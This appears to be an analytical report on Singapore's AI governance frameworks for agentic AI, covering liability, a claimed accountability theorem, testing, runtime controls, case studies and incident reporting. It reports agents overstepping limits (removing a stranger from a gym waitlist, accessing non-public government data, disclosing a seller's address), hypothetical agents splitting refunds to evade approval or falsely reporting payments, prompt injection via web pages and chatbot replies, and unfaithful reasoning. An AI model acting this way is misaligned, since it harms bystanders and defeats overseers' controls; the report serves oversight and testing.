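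In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) call this kind of problem a "legal attribution gap". Technical systems can show that an agent exists and had permission to use a tool, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They leave open whether deployers should face strict liability, which would make the agency pay without proof of fault. This would spare the customer an argument about blame, but they warn that it could discourage companies from using agents unless those companies also had practical ways to manage and insure the risk.

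Courts elsewhere have started to answer some of these questions. Blycha and colleagues cite two cases. In one, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In the other, an American court let a claim proceed against Workday, which sells screening software, on the basis that it had acted as an employer's agent. The first decision supports IMDA's focus on the deployer, while the second suggests that the vendor may also be held responsible.

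### The case for putting the deployer at the centre

Wang argues that IMDA has the right focus. The paper asks who should have the final say over an AI system's actions in a business, the company that developed the model or the company that deployed it. Wang's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whether an action is acceptable depends on local facts, such as who the recipient is, what the contract allows and which manager may grant an exception.
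2. The deployer knows these facts and the model developer usually does not.
3. The deployer also bears the legal and commercial consequences.
4. The deployer should therefore have the final say over the action.

Wang compares guidance from the European Union, the United States, Singapore, Japan and Canada, and places Singapore among those that put the most responsibility on the deployer. The main objection to this approach is that the developer may be the only one able to detect a dangerous ability before release. Wang accepts this and proposes that developers decide whether a model is safe to release and deployers decide whether a particular action may go ahead.

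The first two premises are convincing for ordinary business decisions, since no model developer could know whether a law firm has approved a particular expert witness to receive a file. The premises are weaker for the leaked passport number, because a crucial fact there was how easily hidden text could fool the model, and the developer was better placed to know that. Wang answers that developers should disclose more, but this would help only if deployers could understand the disclosures and act on them.

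The third premise is only partly true. The travel agency may lose money and customers, but the person whose passport number leaked also bears the consequences and had no say. This is a reason to make the deployer accountable to that person as well as giving it authority. Wang works on a competing design for recording and approving agents' actions, and acknowledges that this may bias the paper towards deployers.

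### A claimed proof that accountability can run out

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, challenge an assumption that IMDA and Wang share, which is that someone can always be accountable. They claim to prove that in some groups of people and AI agents, no division of responsibility among the members can meet four conditions:

- **Attributability.** Only members who helped cause an outcome bear responsibility for it.
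- **Foreseeability.** A member's share cannot exceed the probability that the member could have given the outcome beforehand.
- **Non-vacuity.** At least one member has a share above some minimum.
- **Completeness.** The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem applies only to groups with a feedback loop, in which each member influences the next and the last influences the first. The loop must include at least one person and one AI agent. Each agent in the loop gets an autonomy score from 0 to 1, which is how often it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by how independent its beliefs are from the supervisor's. If the smallest loop has *n* members and the lowest score is above 1 − 1/*n*, responsibility can no longer be fully assigned.

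With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. Suppose the lowest score is 0.7. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member could then foresee certain outcomes of the loop with a probability above 0.3, so each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 90%, so at least 10% belongs to nobody. More audits would not help unless they also made the agents less autonomous.

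The proof makes three further assumptions. Each agent's behaviour must be, at least approximately, a mixture of what a person would want and what the agent chooses independently. A member must be able to foresee an outcome if and only if the member affects it. And the feedback must settle into a single stable pattern, so the theorem does not cover agents that provoke each other into ever larger reactions.

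The foreseeability condition is the weakest part. Suppose three colleagues, with no AI involved, each know that their plan has a 1% chance of injuring someone. If it does, the condition caps each person's share of the responsibility at 1% and assigns the other 97% to nobody, which few people would accept. Blycha and colleagues note that foreseeability in negligence law concerns the kind of harm, not the precise way it happened, so a person can be fully liable for an unlikely accident. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that the members' probabilities add up to at least 1 in order to show that responsibility can always be assigned below the threshold, but this assumption excludes cases like this one.

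The proof also has a gap, because members can have little information about an outcome and still give it a high probability. For example, someone who knows nothing about the agents can still predict an outcome that happens 95% of the time. The result therefore seems to depend at least as much on how rare an outcome is as on how autonomous the agents are.

Even if the theorem were sound, most of the cases in IMDA's framework would probably fall outside it. At Bank of Singapore, the agents draft and a person reviews, which Tibebu and Shemtaga treat as a one-way process that poses no problem. PwC's agents have feedback loops, but apparently only among themselves. Dayos does have a loop that includes a person. Its agent proposes a solution, the employee can object, and the agent tries again. The threshold for a loop with two members is 0.5. An agent that resets passwords with the user's confirmation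 should score far below that, though nobody has measured it. OpenClaw with loose permissions might come closer to the threshold.

Tibebu and Shemtaga do not have a real system above the threshold of 0.667 either. Their invented hospital scores 0.175 and their trading firm 0.621, and the trading firm crosses the threshold only after they raise its agents' autonomy. They also ran the calculation on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but they acknowledge that this checks the model's consistency, not whether it describes real deployments.

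IMDA's approach also avoids the theorem by rejecting one of its conditions. It makes the deployer answer for an agent's actions, however little the deployer foresaw, much as employers often answer for their staff's mistakes. Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that one party can be made responsible, but think this gives up the link between responsibility, cause and foresight. That may be an acceptable trade-off for a customer seeking redress. The theorem would not apply to the leaked passport number anyway, because the attacker's text reached the agent and the data went out without any feedback loop. But several companies could have prevented that leak, and the framework has no rule for dividing the cost among them.

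## Technical controls, testing and monitoring

If the travel agency or its vendor had tested whether the booking agent would follow instructions on a web page, it could have found the weakness before an attacker did. Singapore's frameworks have recommended testing since 2020, but the focus of that testing has changed. PDPC concentrated on the model and the data behind it. Later guidance focused on finished applications, and IMDA now wants deployers to test the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer.

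### Operations management in 2020

PDPC put testing under "operations management", the third of its four areas of practice, and began with data. An organisation should know the lineage of its data, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since. It should also check whether the data is accurate, complete, recent and representative. For example, a facial recognition model trained only on Asian faces may fail on other people. Suade Labs, a regulatory software company, labels its datasets so it can trace inconsistencies to their source.

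For the model itself, PDPC listed several measures, most of which have a rough counterpart in IMDA's advice on agents:

| 2020 measure | What it requires | Nearest counterpart for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | The model makes the same decision in the same situation | Running each test many times |
| Robustness | The model copes with errors and bad input | Testing how the agent reacts to errors and unusual cases |
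| Regular tuning | The organisation updates the model as customers and goals change | Continuous testing and change management |
| Traceability | Records show how the system reached a decision and what data it used | Logs of every step |
| Auditability | The system is ready for auditors to assess its algorithms, data and design | Logs that nobody can delete, and regular audits |
| Reproducibility | An independent team can get the same results from the organisation's documentation | None, though accredited outside testers come close |

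PDPC treated robustness and regular tuning as basic. It thought traceability, auditability and reproducibility needed more resources, and suggested them for particular features or situations. Traceability has since become basic too, because IMDA now counts logging among an agent's usual components. This change makes sense because an agent may take different steps when rerun, so without a log nobody may be able to find out what it did. With a credit score, an investigator can often reconstruct the result by running the model again on the same data.

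PDPC also wanted tests to resemble real conditions. If every worker wears a white lab coat while a warehouse robot is learning to avoid people, the robot may learn to avoid lab coats instead of people. Testers should therefore vary the clothing and the obstacles.

### From AI Verify to the Starter Kit

PDPC described good tests but left companies to build them. AI Verify, which IMDA and PDPC launched in 2022, gave companies a ready-made testing framework and software toolkit. The framework is a checklist of processes that follows 11 principles of AI governance. The toolkit tests a model and produces a report that companies can share with customers and others to demonstrate transparency, according to *AI testing and governance framework*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. A company could use the checklist to show that it regularly tests for bias even if its test is poor.

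The 2024 framework called for independent testing of generative AI to common standards. In 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation ran a pilot with more than 30 companies to test real applications. In one test, the firm Prism Eval examined Changi Airport's customer service chatbot using software that writes hostile prompts and adapts them to the replies. AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real-World Generative AI systems* (2025) reports that participants wanted industry standards on what to test and how, more automation, and an accreditation framework for testing.

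In January 2026, the same month as the agentic framework, IMDA responded to the request for standards by publishing its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026). The kit covers five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, data leakage and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A company picks the risks that matter for its application, sets a pass mark, runs the tests and analyses the results. It can use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a marking scheme, and red teaming, in which people or software probe the application and adjust to its answers. Benchmarks are good at finding anticipated faults, and red teaming can find unexpected ones.

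IMDA suggests testing with at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, which is enough to catch common failures but not rare ones. In a footnote, it estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence would take roughly 10,000 prompts, but the correct figure is about 92,000. An application that fails at random once in 10,000 prompts has about a 37% chance of getting through a 10,000-prompt test without a failure.

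The agentic framework never cites the 2024 framework, but it recommends the kit, which IMDA describes as an expansion of "testing and assurance" in the 2024 framework. The 2024 framework's ideas on testing therefore apply to agents indirectly.

### Why the final answer is not enough

IMDA distinguishes output testing, which checks only an application's output, from component testing, which checks its internal parts. It recommends testing components even when the output looks right, because an application can retrieve irrelevant documents and still give the correct answer. The fault may then go unnoticed until a customer asks a harder question.

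An agent's intermediate steps can also cause harm. Chee describes an agent in Australia that had the task of booking a gym class. It found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. The agent could have passed a test that checked only whether the user got a place.

In Version 1.5, IMDA lists four things to test besides the accuracy of outputs. Version 1.0 had already named task execution, compliance with policy and the use of tools. The shop's refund agent, which cannot pay more than S$100 without an employee's approval, shows how each could go wrong:

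| What to test | A fault the test might find |
|---|---|
| Task completion | The agent tells the customer that the refund is on its way but never pays it |
| Policy compliance | The agent splits a S$150 refund into two payments to stay under the limit |
| Tool calls | The agent uses the right payment tool with the wrong order number, or pays before checking that the goods came back |
| Robustness | The payment service is slow to respond, so the agent pays again |

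If an agent splits a customer's payment in two, the customer still receives the correct amount and each payment stays within the software's limit. Only someone who looked at the whole sequence would notice that the agent had avoided the approval required for the full amount. IMDA therefore recommends testing entire workflows, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

It also recommends testing agents both alone and together. The refund agent might pass every test alone but get stuck in a loop with an agent meant to protect revenue, each reversing the other's decisions. A tester can also simulate an attacker taking over one agent, to see how far the damage spreads.

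The test environment should behave like the real one, with working tools and connections. But an agent can do real damage with real tools, so IMDA advises companies to weigh realism against the risk of giving an untested agent access to live systems. For the shop, a copy of the payment service would be a reasonable compromise, provided the copy also fails occasionally, because the double payment would never show up in tests where the service always works.

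Since agents can behave differently each time, companies also need to repeat each test. Suppose the refund agent pays twice in 2% of the cases where the payment service is slow. A single run would miss the fault 98% of the time, and 50 runs would still miss it more than a third of the time. The shop would need about 150 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

Testing agents produces many records to review. IMDA suggests that ordinary software check the structured parts, such as whether the agent called the right tool, and that people or another language model assess the agent's reasoning. Language models can score thousands of records cheaply, but the Starter Kit warns that they can score the same answer differently, prefer longer answers, and share the weaknesses they are supposed to detect. It recommends that human experts check a sample of their scores.

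### Choosing between types of control

Deployers have to choose an agent's controls before they can test whether those controls work, and IMDA added a comparison of the main types in Version 1.5. IMDA generally prefers system-level controls, which software outside the model enforces, to prompt-layer controls, which are instructions to the model. A model may ignore its instructions, and IMDA points out that different users tend to write them differently, while a system-level control can apply the same rule to everyone.

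| Type of control | Example | Where it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-level rule | The payment software rejects refunds above S$100 | High-risk actions and fixed procedures | Cannot judge meaning |
| Model-based check | A second model screens messages for harmful content | Risks that take too many forms for a fixed rule | Makes mistakes of its own |
| Prompt-layer instruction | The agent's instructions tell it to ask when a request is unclear | Matters of interpretation, with other controls behind it | The agent may not comply |

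IMDA does not explain when a prompt alone is enough, but its sample controls for planning rely on prompts, such as one asking the agent to summarise its understanding before it starts. IMDA may have little alternative, because no fixed rule can determine whether a plan matches what the user meant.

Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, relies almost entirely on system-level controls for the agent that runs its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent can use, the rules for expense claims and the most it can pay in total. Salaries and bank details stay in a secure hardware environment, and the agent receives only reference numbers. The hardware blocks and logs any action the credential does not allow.

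IMDA says this design eliminates the risk of an attacker extracting the data from the agent, which seems right as long as the hardware is secure. The controls are weaker against ordinary mistakes. The total includes a margin above base salaries, so one employee could be overpaid without exceeding it. A credential with the wrong contribution rate would authorise the wrong deductions for everyone.

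Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, combines types of control on its agents, which fill in security questionnaires by searching past answers and company policies. A second language model checks whether each answer addresses the question and is supported by the documents, while a separate set of metrics scores its relevance and faithfulness to the evidence. If the agent does not satisfy both within three attempts, the system stops it. One common mistake arose because the agent consulted expired documents, which these checks did not prevent. The company fixed this by organising the documents with their versions and expiry dates so that software could select the current ones. PDPC had asked how recent a dataset was because an old one might produce a bad model, and the same question now applies to whatever an agent reads while it works.

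Version 1.5 also distinguishes controls that a company sets up in advance from runtime controls, which operate while the agent is working. A rate limit, for instance, stops an agent from calling a tool too often, and a validation check can catch harmful content before the agent acts on it. Runtime controls are useful against failures in which each step looks harmless, such as an agent issuing 300 refunds of S$100 in ten minutes.

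People can also perform runtime checks. At Stability Solutions, a blockchain software company, employees vet messages from outsiders before they reach its public-facing agent. This protects the agent well while there are few messages. The company expects the check to become unnecessary as the agent improves, but the case study includes no test for when the agent has improved enough.

### Google and the government test computer-use agents

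Google, IMDA, GovTech and the Cyber Security Agency set up a sandbox to test computer-use agents. They chose three possible uses in the public sector: checking that government digital services work, testing the safety of other companies' chatbots, and helping people apply for social assistance.

The social assistance tests covered data minimisation, which means giving an application only the personal information it needs. The agent received both relevant and irrelevant details about a person and had to tell them apart. IMDA reports that it included irrelevant details in "a significant number of cases". The agent's recorded reasoning suggested that it sometimes considered these details relevant and sometimes assumed it had to pass on everything it had been given.

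A test of task completion would miss this fault, since an application with too much information may still go through. Knowing the apparent cause also helps, because the two mistakes call for different instructions. But the recorded reasoning may not be the real reason for the agent's behaviour. Elsewhere in the framework, IMDA cites Anthropic's research *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*. The developers would need to change the instructions and rerun the test to check the explanation.

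The remedy is also weak by IMDA's own standards, because it consists of more specific prompts. For a form with fixed fields, a deployer could do better by giving the agent only the details the fields require. That would not work for open questions, such as one asking applicants to describe their circumstances.

In the chatbot tests, the agent handled prompts in different languages and formats well, but it had difficulty copying long replies accurately because it read them from screenshots. A safety tester that misreports a chatbot's replies could pass a dangerous chatbot or fail a safe one.

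The partners also tested whether a malicious chatbot could redirect the agent by putting instructions in its replies. The agent sometimes went to web addresses the chatbot supplied. Limiting the agent to approved sites would reduce this risk. IMDA presents these results as general insights and gives no failure rates, so deployers can use them to decide what to test but not to estimate how often such agents fail.

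### City Developments and Knovel test data boundaries

City Developments, a Singapore property company, has an internal system of agents that answers employees' questions about the business. Employees have access to different information, and the company's main worry was that the agents would show employees information they weren't allowed to see. It asked Knovel Engineering, an AI consultancy, to test for this through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a testing programme run by IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation.

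Knovel tested seven user accounts across four business domains, giving 28 combinations. Its testers logged in to accounts with limited access and gradually steered conversations towards information those accounts were not permitted to see. For example, someone with access only to property data might ask about a hotel's quarterly revenue. The testers compared the replies with those an authorised account received. They also checked whether the system's tendency to be helpful could lead it to reveal details of its configuration.

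The comparison is the best part of the design because a tester who has seen the real figures can recognise a vague reply such as "revenue was strong that quarter" as a partial leak, even though it may look harmless. Gradual conversations are also more realistic than single questions, since an employee may stray into a restricted subject without meaning to.

The test could also indicate what kind of control is protecting the data. Rephrasing a question should make no difference if the database checks each user's permissions, but some phrasings may get restricted data when others don't if the agent has only been told to keep subjects separate. In the framework, IMDA describes only the method and refers readers elsewhere for the findings, so the case study does not show whether City Developments' boundaries held. Even a clean result would apply only to the accounts and conversations tested.

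### GovTech's phased release

IMDA recommends releasing an agent gradually because tests cannot cover every situation it will face. A company can limit the early release to certain users, tools or systems. GovTech limited all three when it introduced coding assistants in October 2025. It started with Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode, then added Claude Code in April 2026.

| | First phase | Second phase, beginning in May 2026 |
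|---|---|---|
| Users | GovTech's own employees | Developers in other agencies, then vendors and contractors |
| Outside tools | No connections through the Model Context Protocol | Connections to approved servers, for GovTech's developers first |
| Systems | Low-risk systems with less access to data | Not specified |

GovTech used the first phase to prepare for the second. It built central logging and monitoring, tried out a process for connecting agents to approved tools, and had testers try to break the safeguards. The first approved tool would be Figma, a design application, and others would follow according to demand and risk.

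GovTech's first process for connecting tools required developers to set up complicated software on their own machines. For the second phase, where available, it used sandboxes built into the coding assistants and a connection service managed by Cloudflare instead. Developers have a reason to avoid safeguards that slow them down, so easier ones may be more effective, but GovTech now depends more on outside companies for its controls.

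The case study does not include the number of incidents in the first phase or the results GovTech required before it moved on. Without such criteria, an organisation can end up starting each phase just because enough weeks have passed. A company copying GovTech should decide in advance what would make it delay the next phase or go back to the previous one.

### Monitoring and change management

Once an agent is in use, monitoring lets the company stop failures as they happen, find their causes and check periodically that the system still works. IMDA suggests recording the agent's exchanges with users, its tool use and its reasoning, so that staff can tell where a fault began. It advises companies to decide in advance how to respond to each kind of alert. A minor alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one might mean pausing the agent until somebody has looked at it.

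PDPC warned in 2020 that traceability could produce a large volume of data, and suggested choosing which features to record according to the risk of harm, how proven the system was and what regulators required. Agents make this problem worse because they take many steps very quickly. IMDA advises giving priority to high-risk activities, such as payments and changes to databases. This is sensible for alerts but riskier for deciding which records to keep, because the harmful step may be one that nobody considered risky, like the email to the loan applicant's employer.

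In Version 1.5, IMDA added advice on change management, because a small change to one agent can affect others that depend on it. It lists four kinds of trigger for a review:

- technical changes, such as a new version of the model or a modified tool;
- changes in the environment, such as using the agent in a different line of business;
- problems with performance, such as unusual behaviour or more mistakes;
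- new regulatory requirements.

Refining a prompt may need only a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full governance review. A change that affects high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment immediately.

PDPC's comparable advice in 2020 was to tune models regularly to keep up with customers' behaviour. PDPC worried that models would become outdated, while IMDA also worries that changing a model might break something. That risk is real, but a company that makes every update slow to approve may end up running an old model with known faults.

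Treating prompt refinements as minor is questionable because some companies keep their agents' limits in the prompt, where deleting a single sentence could remove a safeguard. It would be safer to classify a change by what the altered text controls, and to repeat the relevant tests even after small edits.

### The measures of 14 October 2026

The testing guidelines that the ministry promised in January were published on 14 October as the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) describes it as a first version. IMDA consulted Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies that deploy or test agents, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel.

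AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists the new kit's four steps: identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the agent's logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. The January kit had three steps, with monitoring and retesting at the end of the last one. Making them a separate step suits agents because their tools and surroundings keep changing after release. The new kit also covers what an agent does throughout a task, including whether it stays within its permissions and whether the safeguards work.

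Besides the gym booking, IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave two other recent examples of what can go wrong, Chee reports. In one, an experimental OpenAI agent got into an Australian government system and accessed non-public information. In the other, a Meta agent gave a Facebook Marketplace seller's home address to a buyer and arranged a visit without telling the seller. The Marketplace agent could have completed the user's task perfectly and still put someone else at risk, so testers should also check for harm to people other than the user.

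On the same day, Ng named the first five firms in the AI Tester Accreditation Programme: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Josephine Teo had announced the programme in May. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) reports that it is said to be the first in Asia. The programme provides the accreditation that participants in the 2025 pilot had requested.

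The AI Verify Foundation runs the tester accreditation programme and charges firms no fee. The foundation assesses their technical skill, track record, finances, capacity and range of services, and firms must apply for renewal after 12 months. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe. An assessment covers an agreed set of risks at one point in time, so a model update the following week could make the results out of date. The company that commissioned the assessment remains responsible for any residual risk.

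### Pass marks and the testers themselves

None of these documents sets a general pass mark. IMDA says each organisation must choose its own, because an error rate that is acceptable in a poetry application could be dangerous in a medical one. But it recommends a threshold of zero in benchmark tests for illegal content and certain other severe harms. For other tests, an organisation can compare its application's performance with that of humans, similar products, the underlying model or the application's previous version.

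These comparisons are harder to make for agents. The shop may not know how often its employees used to make refund mistakes, and a similar product may have different tools and permissions. Published scores for the underlying model are also of limited use, because so much of an agent's behaviour depends on what the deployer has connected to it.

An agent that meets a threshold of zero failures in testing may still fail in use. If the refund agent makes no unauthorised payments in 100 test runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as 3%, since an agent that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing all 100. At 2,000 requests a day, that rate would mean about 60 unauthorised payments daily. A pass mark therefore needs to specify the number and variety of test runs as well as the score.

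IMDA tells companies to set the threshold before testing so that they cannot change it to suit the results. However, it lets them lower the threshold after seeing the results if they can justify doing so, for example because another safeguard would catch the errors. This is reasonable in principle, but the company judges its own justification and wants to release the agent. pymetrics, which PDPC used as an example in 2020, had a firmer standard to follow. American employment guidelines suggested that if the company's model selected 50 of 100 men, it should select at least 40 of 100 equally qualified women. There is no widely accepted equivalent for most of what agents do.

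Accreditation by the AI Verify Foundation gives buyers some assurance about testers, but the Foundation's description of the programme mentions no outside review of its own assessments. The Foundation also introduces accredited firms to potential customers and is a subsidiary of IMDA, which writes the testing guidance. Its listed criteria do not include independence from the client. This could matter because some testers also advise companies on AI or build it for them, and a firm should not test an agent it helped design.

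It is also unclear how far the first accreditations apply to agents. The AI Verify Foundation said the programme was for firms that test generative AI applications, and gave the January kit as an example of the guidelines it would use. Ng said each firm's accreditation covers specific kinds of testing, so a company with an agent should ask whether the firm has the skills to examine tool calls and logs.

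Singapore has proposed an international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI, which could eventually make test results easier to compare. Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* explains that the standard builds on AI Verify and the January kit, and should make results more reproducible. That would revive PDPC's aim of letting an independent team repeat a test and get the same result. To repeat a test of an agent, the team would need the same tools, permissions and test environment as well as the same prompts, and a company may be reluctant to share these with outsiders.

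## Subjects in the earlier frameworks that the agentic framework leaves out

When a new guidance document leaves out a subject that an older one covered, whether the older advice still applies depends on how the two documents relate. If the new document replaces the older one, the old advice lapses. If it adds to the older one, the advice still applies and readers need both documents. The advice also still applies if the new document relies on readers already following it but doesn't repeat or cite it, though a company may then never find it.

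### How the three documents relate

In this series, new versions have replaced only earlier versions of the same document. The second edition of the 2020 framework replaced the first, and Version 1.5 of the agentic framework replaced Version 1.0. None of the 2020, 2024 or 2026 texts withdraws either of the others.

The agentic framework explicitly adds to the 2020 one. IMDA says that existing principles "such as transparency, accountability and fairness" continue to apply, though companies have to work out what they mean for agents. Explainability, one of the 2020 principles, is not named, but "such as" shows that the list is incomplete, so the omission does not mean that IMDA has abandoned it.

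The 2024 framework is less clear about whether it replaces the 2020 one. In a footnote, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA say the 2020 practices have been "incorporated into and expanded under" one of the nine dimensions, trusted development and deployment, which suggests replacement. But they also write in that dimension's main text that the 2020 principles "continue to be relevant", and its three pages contain neither the 2020 risk matrix nor the advice on tracing where data came from. A company that read only the 2024 document would miss most of the 2020 advice.

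The 2026 framework appears to rely on the 2024 framework without citing it. IMDA tells deployers to add controls for agents on top of "baseline software and LLM controls", but does not list the baseline controls. The 2024 framework describes several such controls, including filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and retrieval, which supplies the model with facts from trusted sources. However, IMDA may have had general industry practice in mind.

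### What became of each subject

In this table, "changed" includes subjects that IMDA narrowed, and "referred back" means that it sends readers to earlier guidance.

| Earlier subject | Agentic framework | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **2020:** Internal governance | Changed | Adds duties for security teams and ordinary users |
| **2020:** Human involvement | Changed | Uses approval points within a task instead of one arrangement per decision |
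| **2020:** Operations management | Changed | Extends tests and logs to an agent's steps, but drops most advice on data for training |
| **2020:** Stakeholder communication | Changed | Keeps disclosure and a human contact, but not opt-outs or explanations for people affected |
| **2024:** Accountability | Changed | Keeps the division of responsibility, but not indemnities, insurance or liability law |
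| **2024:** Data | Absent | Has no advice on the quality of training data or on copyright |
| **2024:** Trusted development and deployment | Changed | Tells deployers to ask vendors for disclosures, but proposes no standard "food label" for models |
| **2024:** Incident reporting | Changed | Keeps internal alerts and escalation, but not reports to outside bodies |
| **2024:** Testing and assurance | Referred back | Recommends IMDA's January testing kit, then adds tests for agents |
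| **2024:** Security | Kept | Retains secure design, input checks and threat modelling, and adds new threats |
| **2024:** Content provenance | Absent | Mentions it only when describing one company's product |
| **2024:** Safety and alignment research | Absent | Does not call for research |
| **2024:** AI for public good | Absent | Keeps only staff training, mainly to preserve skills and oversight |

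All four subjects missing from the agentic framework come from the 2024 framework. But the table understates how much of the 2020 framework is missing, because an area marked "changed" may have lost an important part.

### Training data

This gap is mostly harmless. Many deployers buy a model and never train one, and those that do train one can still use the advice in the 2020 framework. PDPC explains there, for example, how a badly set camera can skew every picture in a dataset in the same way, and recommends using separate data for training and testing. The copyright questions in the 2024 framework are mainly for lawmakers and model developers.

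IMDA advises deployers to feed what they learn from monitoring back into their training datasets, but it does not repeat PDPC's 2020 warning that reusing data that has already passed through a model could create "reinforcement bias". Suppose a shop's refund agent wrongly refuses customers who have lost their receipts, and most of them give up. The log shows their cases as closed. If the shop trains the next version on that log, the new agent will learn to refuse such customers too. Someone should therefore check a sample of the refusals before the shop reuses the records.

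### Explaining decisions to the people they affect

PDPC recognised that a technical account of an algorithm might not help an ordinary person. It suggested counterfactuals, such as telling a loan applicant that the bank would have approved the loan if their average debt had been 15% lower. It also proposed a principle of equivalence, under which a company discloses as much about an AI decision as it would about a human one. It allowed exceptions, because explaining a fraud detection system in detail could help people evade it. PDPC advised companies that decided not to let people opt out of AI to consider offering other recourse, such as a review of the decision.

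A deployer can still follow this advice, but the counterfactual is harder to produce for an agent. With a scoring model, the bank can lower the debt figure, run the model again and see whether the result changes. A lending agent may take different steps the second time. If the bank ran the altered case 100 times and the agent approved the loan in 70 of those runs, the bank could say only that approval would have been likely. The agent may also have refused the loan because of something it found while handling the application, such as an employer's reply about the applicant's salary.

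The bank also cannot pass on the agent's written reasoning as an explanation, since IMDA warns that it may not faithfully explain what the agent did. A better design would let the agent collect the information and leave the decision to a fixed rule or a scoring model, which the bank can explain. The principle of equivalence would still be useful for the steps before the decision. If a human loan officer would tell the applicant about contacting the employer, the bank should also disclose that the agent emailed the employer.

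### Content provenance

The 2024 framework discusses using hidden watermarks and protected records of a piece of content's origin and later edits to show where it came from. It acknowledges that, at the time, only the company that added a watermark could read it, and that people could strip these records from a file.

Omitting the 2024 advice on labelling matters little for a chatbot or a sales agent, because IMDA wants companies to tell users at the point of interaction that they are dealing with an agent. This disclosure doesn't help someone who later receives a forwarded copy of the agent's work. If that work were text, the 2024 advice would not help much either, because labelling methods were less developed for text than for images, video and audio.

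The 2024 framework did not consider that agents also act on content other people send them. A fraudster could send the refund agent an AI-generated photo of a broken vase and receive S$100 within seconds. Checking the photo for a watermark or a record of its origin might catch a careless fraudster, but a photo without either could be genuine or fake. The shop would do better to ask for the vase back, or to have an employee review customers who make repeated claims.

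### Alignment research and wider public benefit

A guide for deployers can reasonably leave out alignment research, but that research is still needed. In 2024, the AI Verify Foundation and IMDA said that training models on human feedback, the main alignment method, had limitations, and that most alignment research took place inside AI companies. Deployers could contribute evidence of how agents fail in ordinary use, which outside researchers often lack, but they would need somewhere to send it.

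Most of the public benefits in the 2024 framework are also matters for governments. Energy use is a partial exception. The 2024 framework says developers are better placed to work on efficient computing, but a deployer decides whether to use an agent that calls a model 50 times for a task that a simpler program could do. PDPC set jobs aside for separate study in 2020, and the 2024 framework called for governments and companies to redesign work together. IMDA's 2026 framework deals mainly with skills inside the company. A firm that replaces its helpdesk staff with an agent will find advice there on keeping the remaining employees competent, but none on the people who lose their jobs.

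### Incident reporting

Incident reporting is the most serious omission, because deployers can act on it and agents make it more important. In 2020, PDPC asked companies to keep the appropriate level of management informed about problems with their AI. The 2024 framework extended reporting to people outside the company, and the agentic framework returns to internal measures:

| Stage | 2024 framework | Agentic framework |
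|---|---|---|
| Before any harm | Outside researchers report weaknesses, and the developer typically has 90 days to fix them before publication | The company's own teams look for weaknesses |
| During a failure | Monitoring, to catch malfunctions before users notice | Alerts, a pause in the agent's work and escalation to a supervisor |
| Afterwards | An internal process and, depending on the impact, notice to the public and governments | Logs that nobody can delete, debugging and audits |
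| Helping others learn | Trusted centres that collect and share reports | An invitation to send IMDA case studies |

The case studies are a poor substitute for incident reports because IMDA asks for examples of responsible deployment, and companies are unlikely to volunteer failures such as leaks of customer data. IMDA also recommends giving users a human contact, but the information users provide this way goes only to the company.

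Internal logging is not enough for agents, because many companies may use the same product and a fault in one copy is probably present in the others. Suppose 50 shops use the same refund agent, and a fraudster finds wording that makes it approve every request. If each shop lost S$200,000, together they could lose S$10 million in a day. If the first shop immediately warned the vendor, the vendor could block the wording or switch the agent off before the fraudster reached the rest. Better logs at the other 49 shops would only help them trace their losses afterwards.

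Agents can also harm organisations that never chose to use them. Blycha and colleagues cite a lawsuit that California filed against OpenAI in November 2026, after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's agents and models. The state alleges that OpenAI tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. People may not know that an agent has entered their systems until its operator tells them, and the agentic framework does not advise operators to do so.

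Published reports may also affect who is legally responsible. Blycha and colleagues argue that deployers ought to know this kind of harm can happen, because incidents of agents exceeding their instructions and taking irreversible actions have now been published. A deployer would find it harder to claim that such an accident was unforeseeable. This should encourage precautions, but it also gives companies a reason to keep quiet about their own failures, so purely voluntary reporting may produce few reports.

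The 2024 text covers some of this gap, but not in enough detail for a deployer to follow. The AI Verify Foundation and IMDA said that "severe" incidents would need to be defined, and they did not name a body in Singapore to receive reports. Their main legal example was the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, such as a death or serious damage to property, within 15 days of becoming aware of them. A threshold like this could miss an agent that does a little harm to thousands of people. It would also exclude near misses, such as an agent that tries to delete a database and fails because it lacks permission. Near misses are useful to share because they reveal a fault before anyone is hurt.

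The usual 90-day period for fixing software before a flaw is disclosed also suits agents poorly. Harmful prompts are easy to copy, so 90 days may be too long to leave other users unaware of one. But publishing the exact wording immediately would help attackers, and the developer may have no complete fix. A deployer should tell the vendor at once and warn similar companies privately, and a trusted sharing centre would help with those warnings. The deployer must still meet its duties under other laws. PDPC made clear in 2020 that following its framework did not excuse a company from them.

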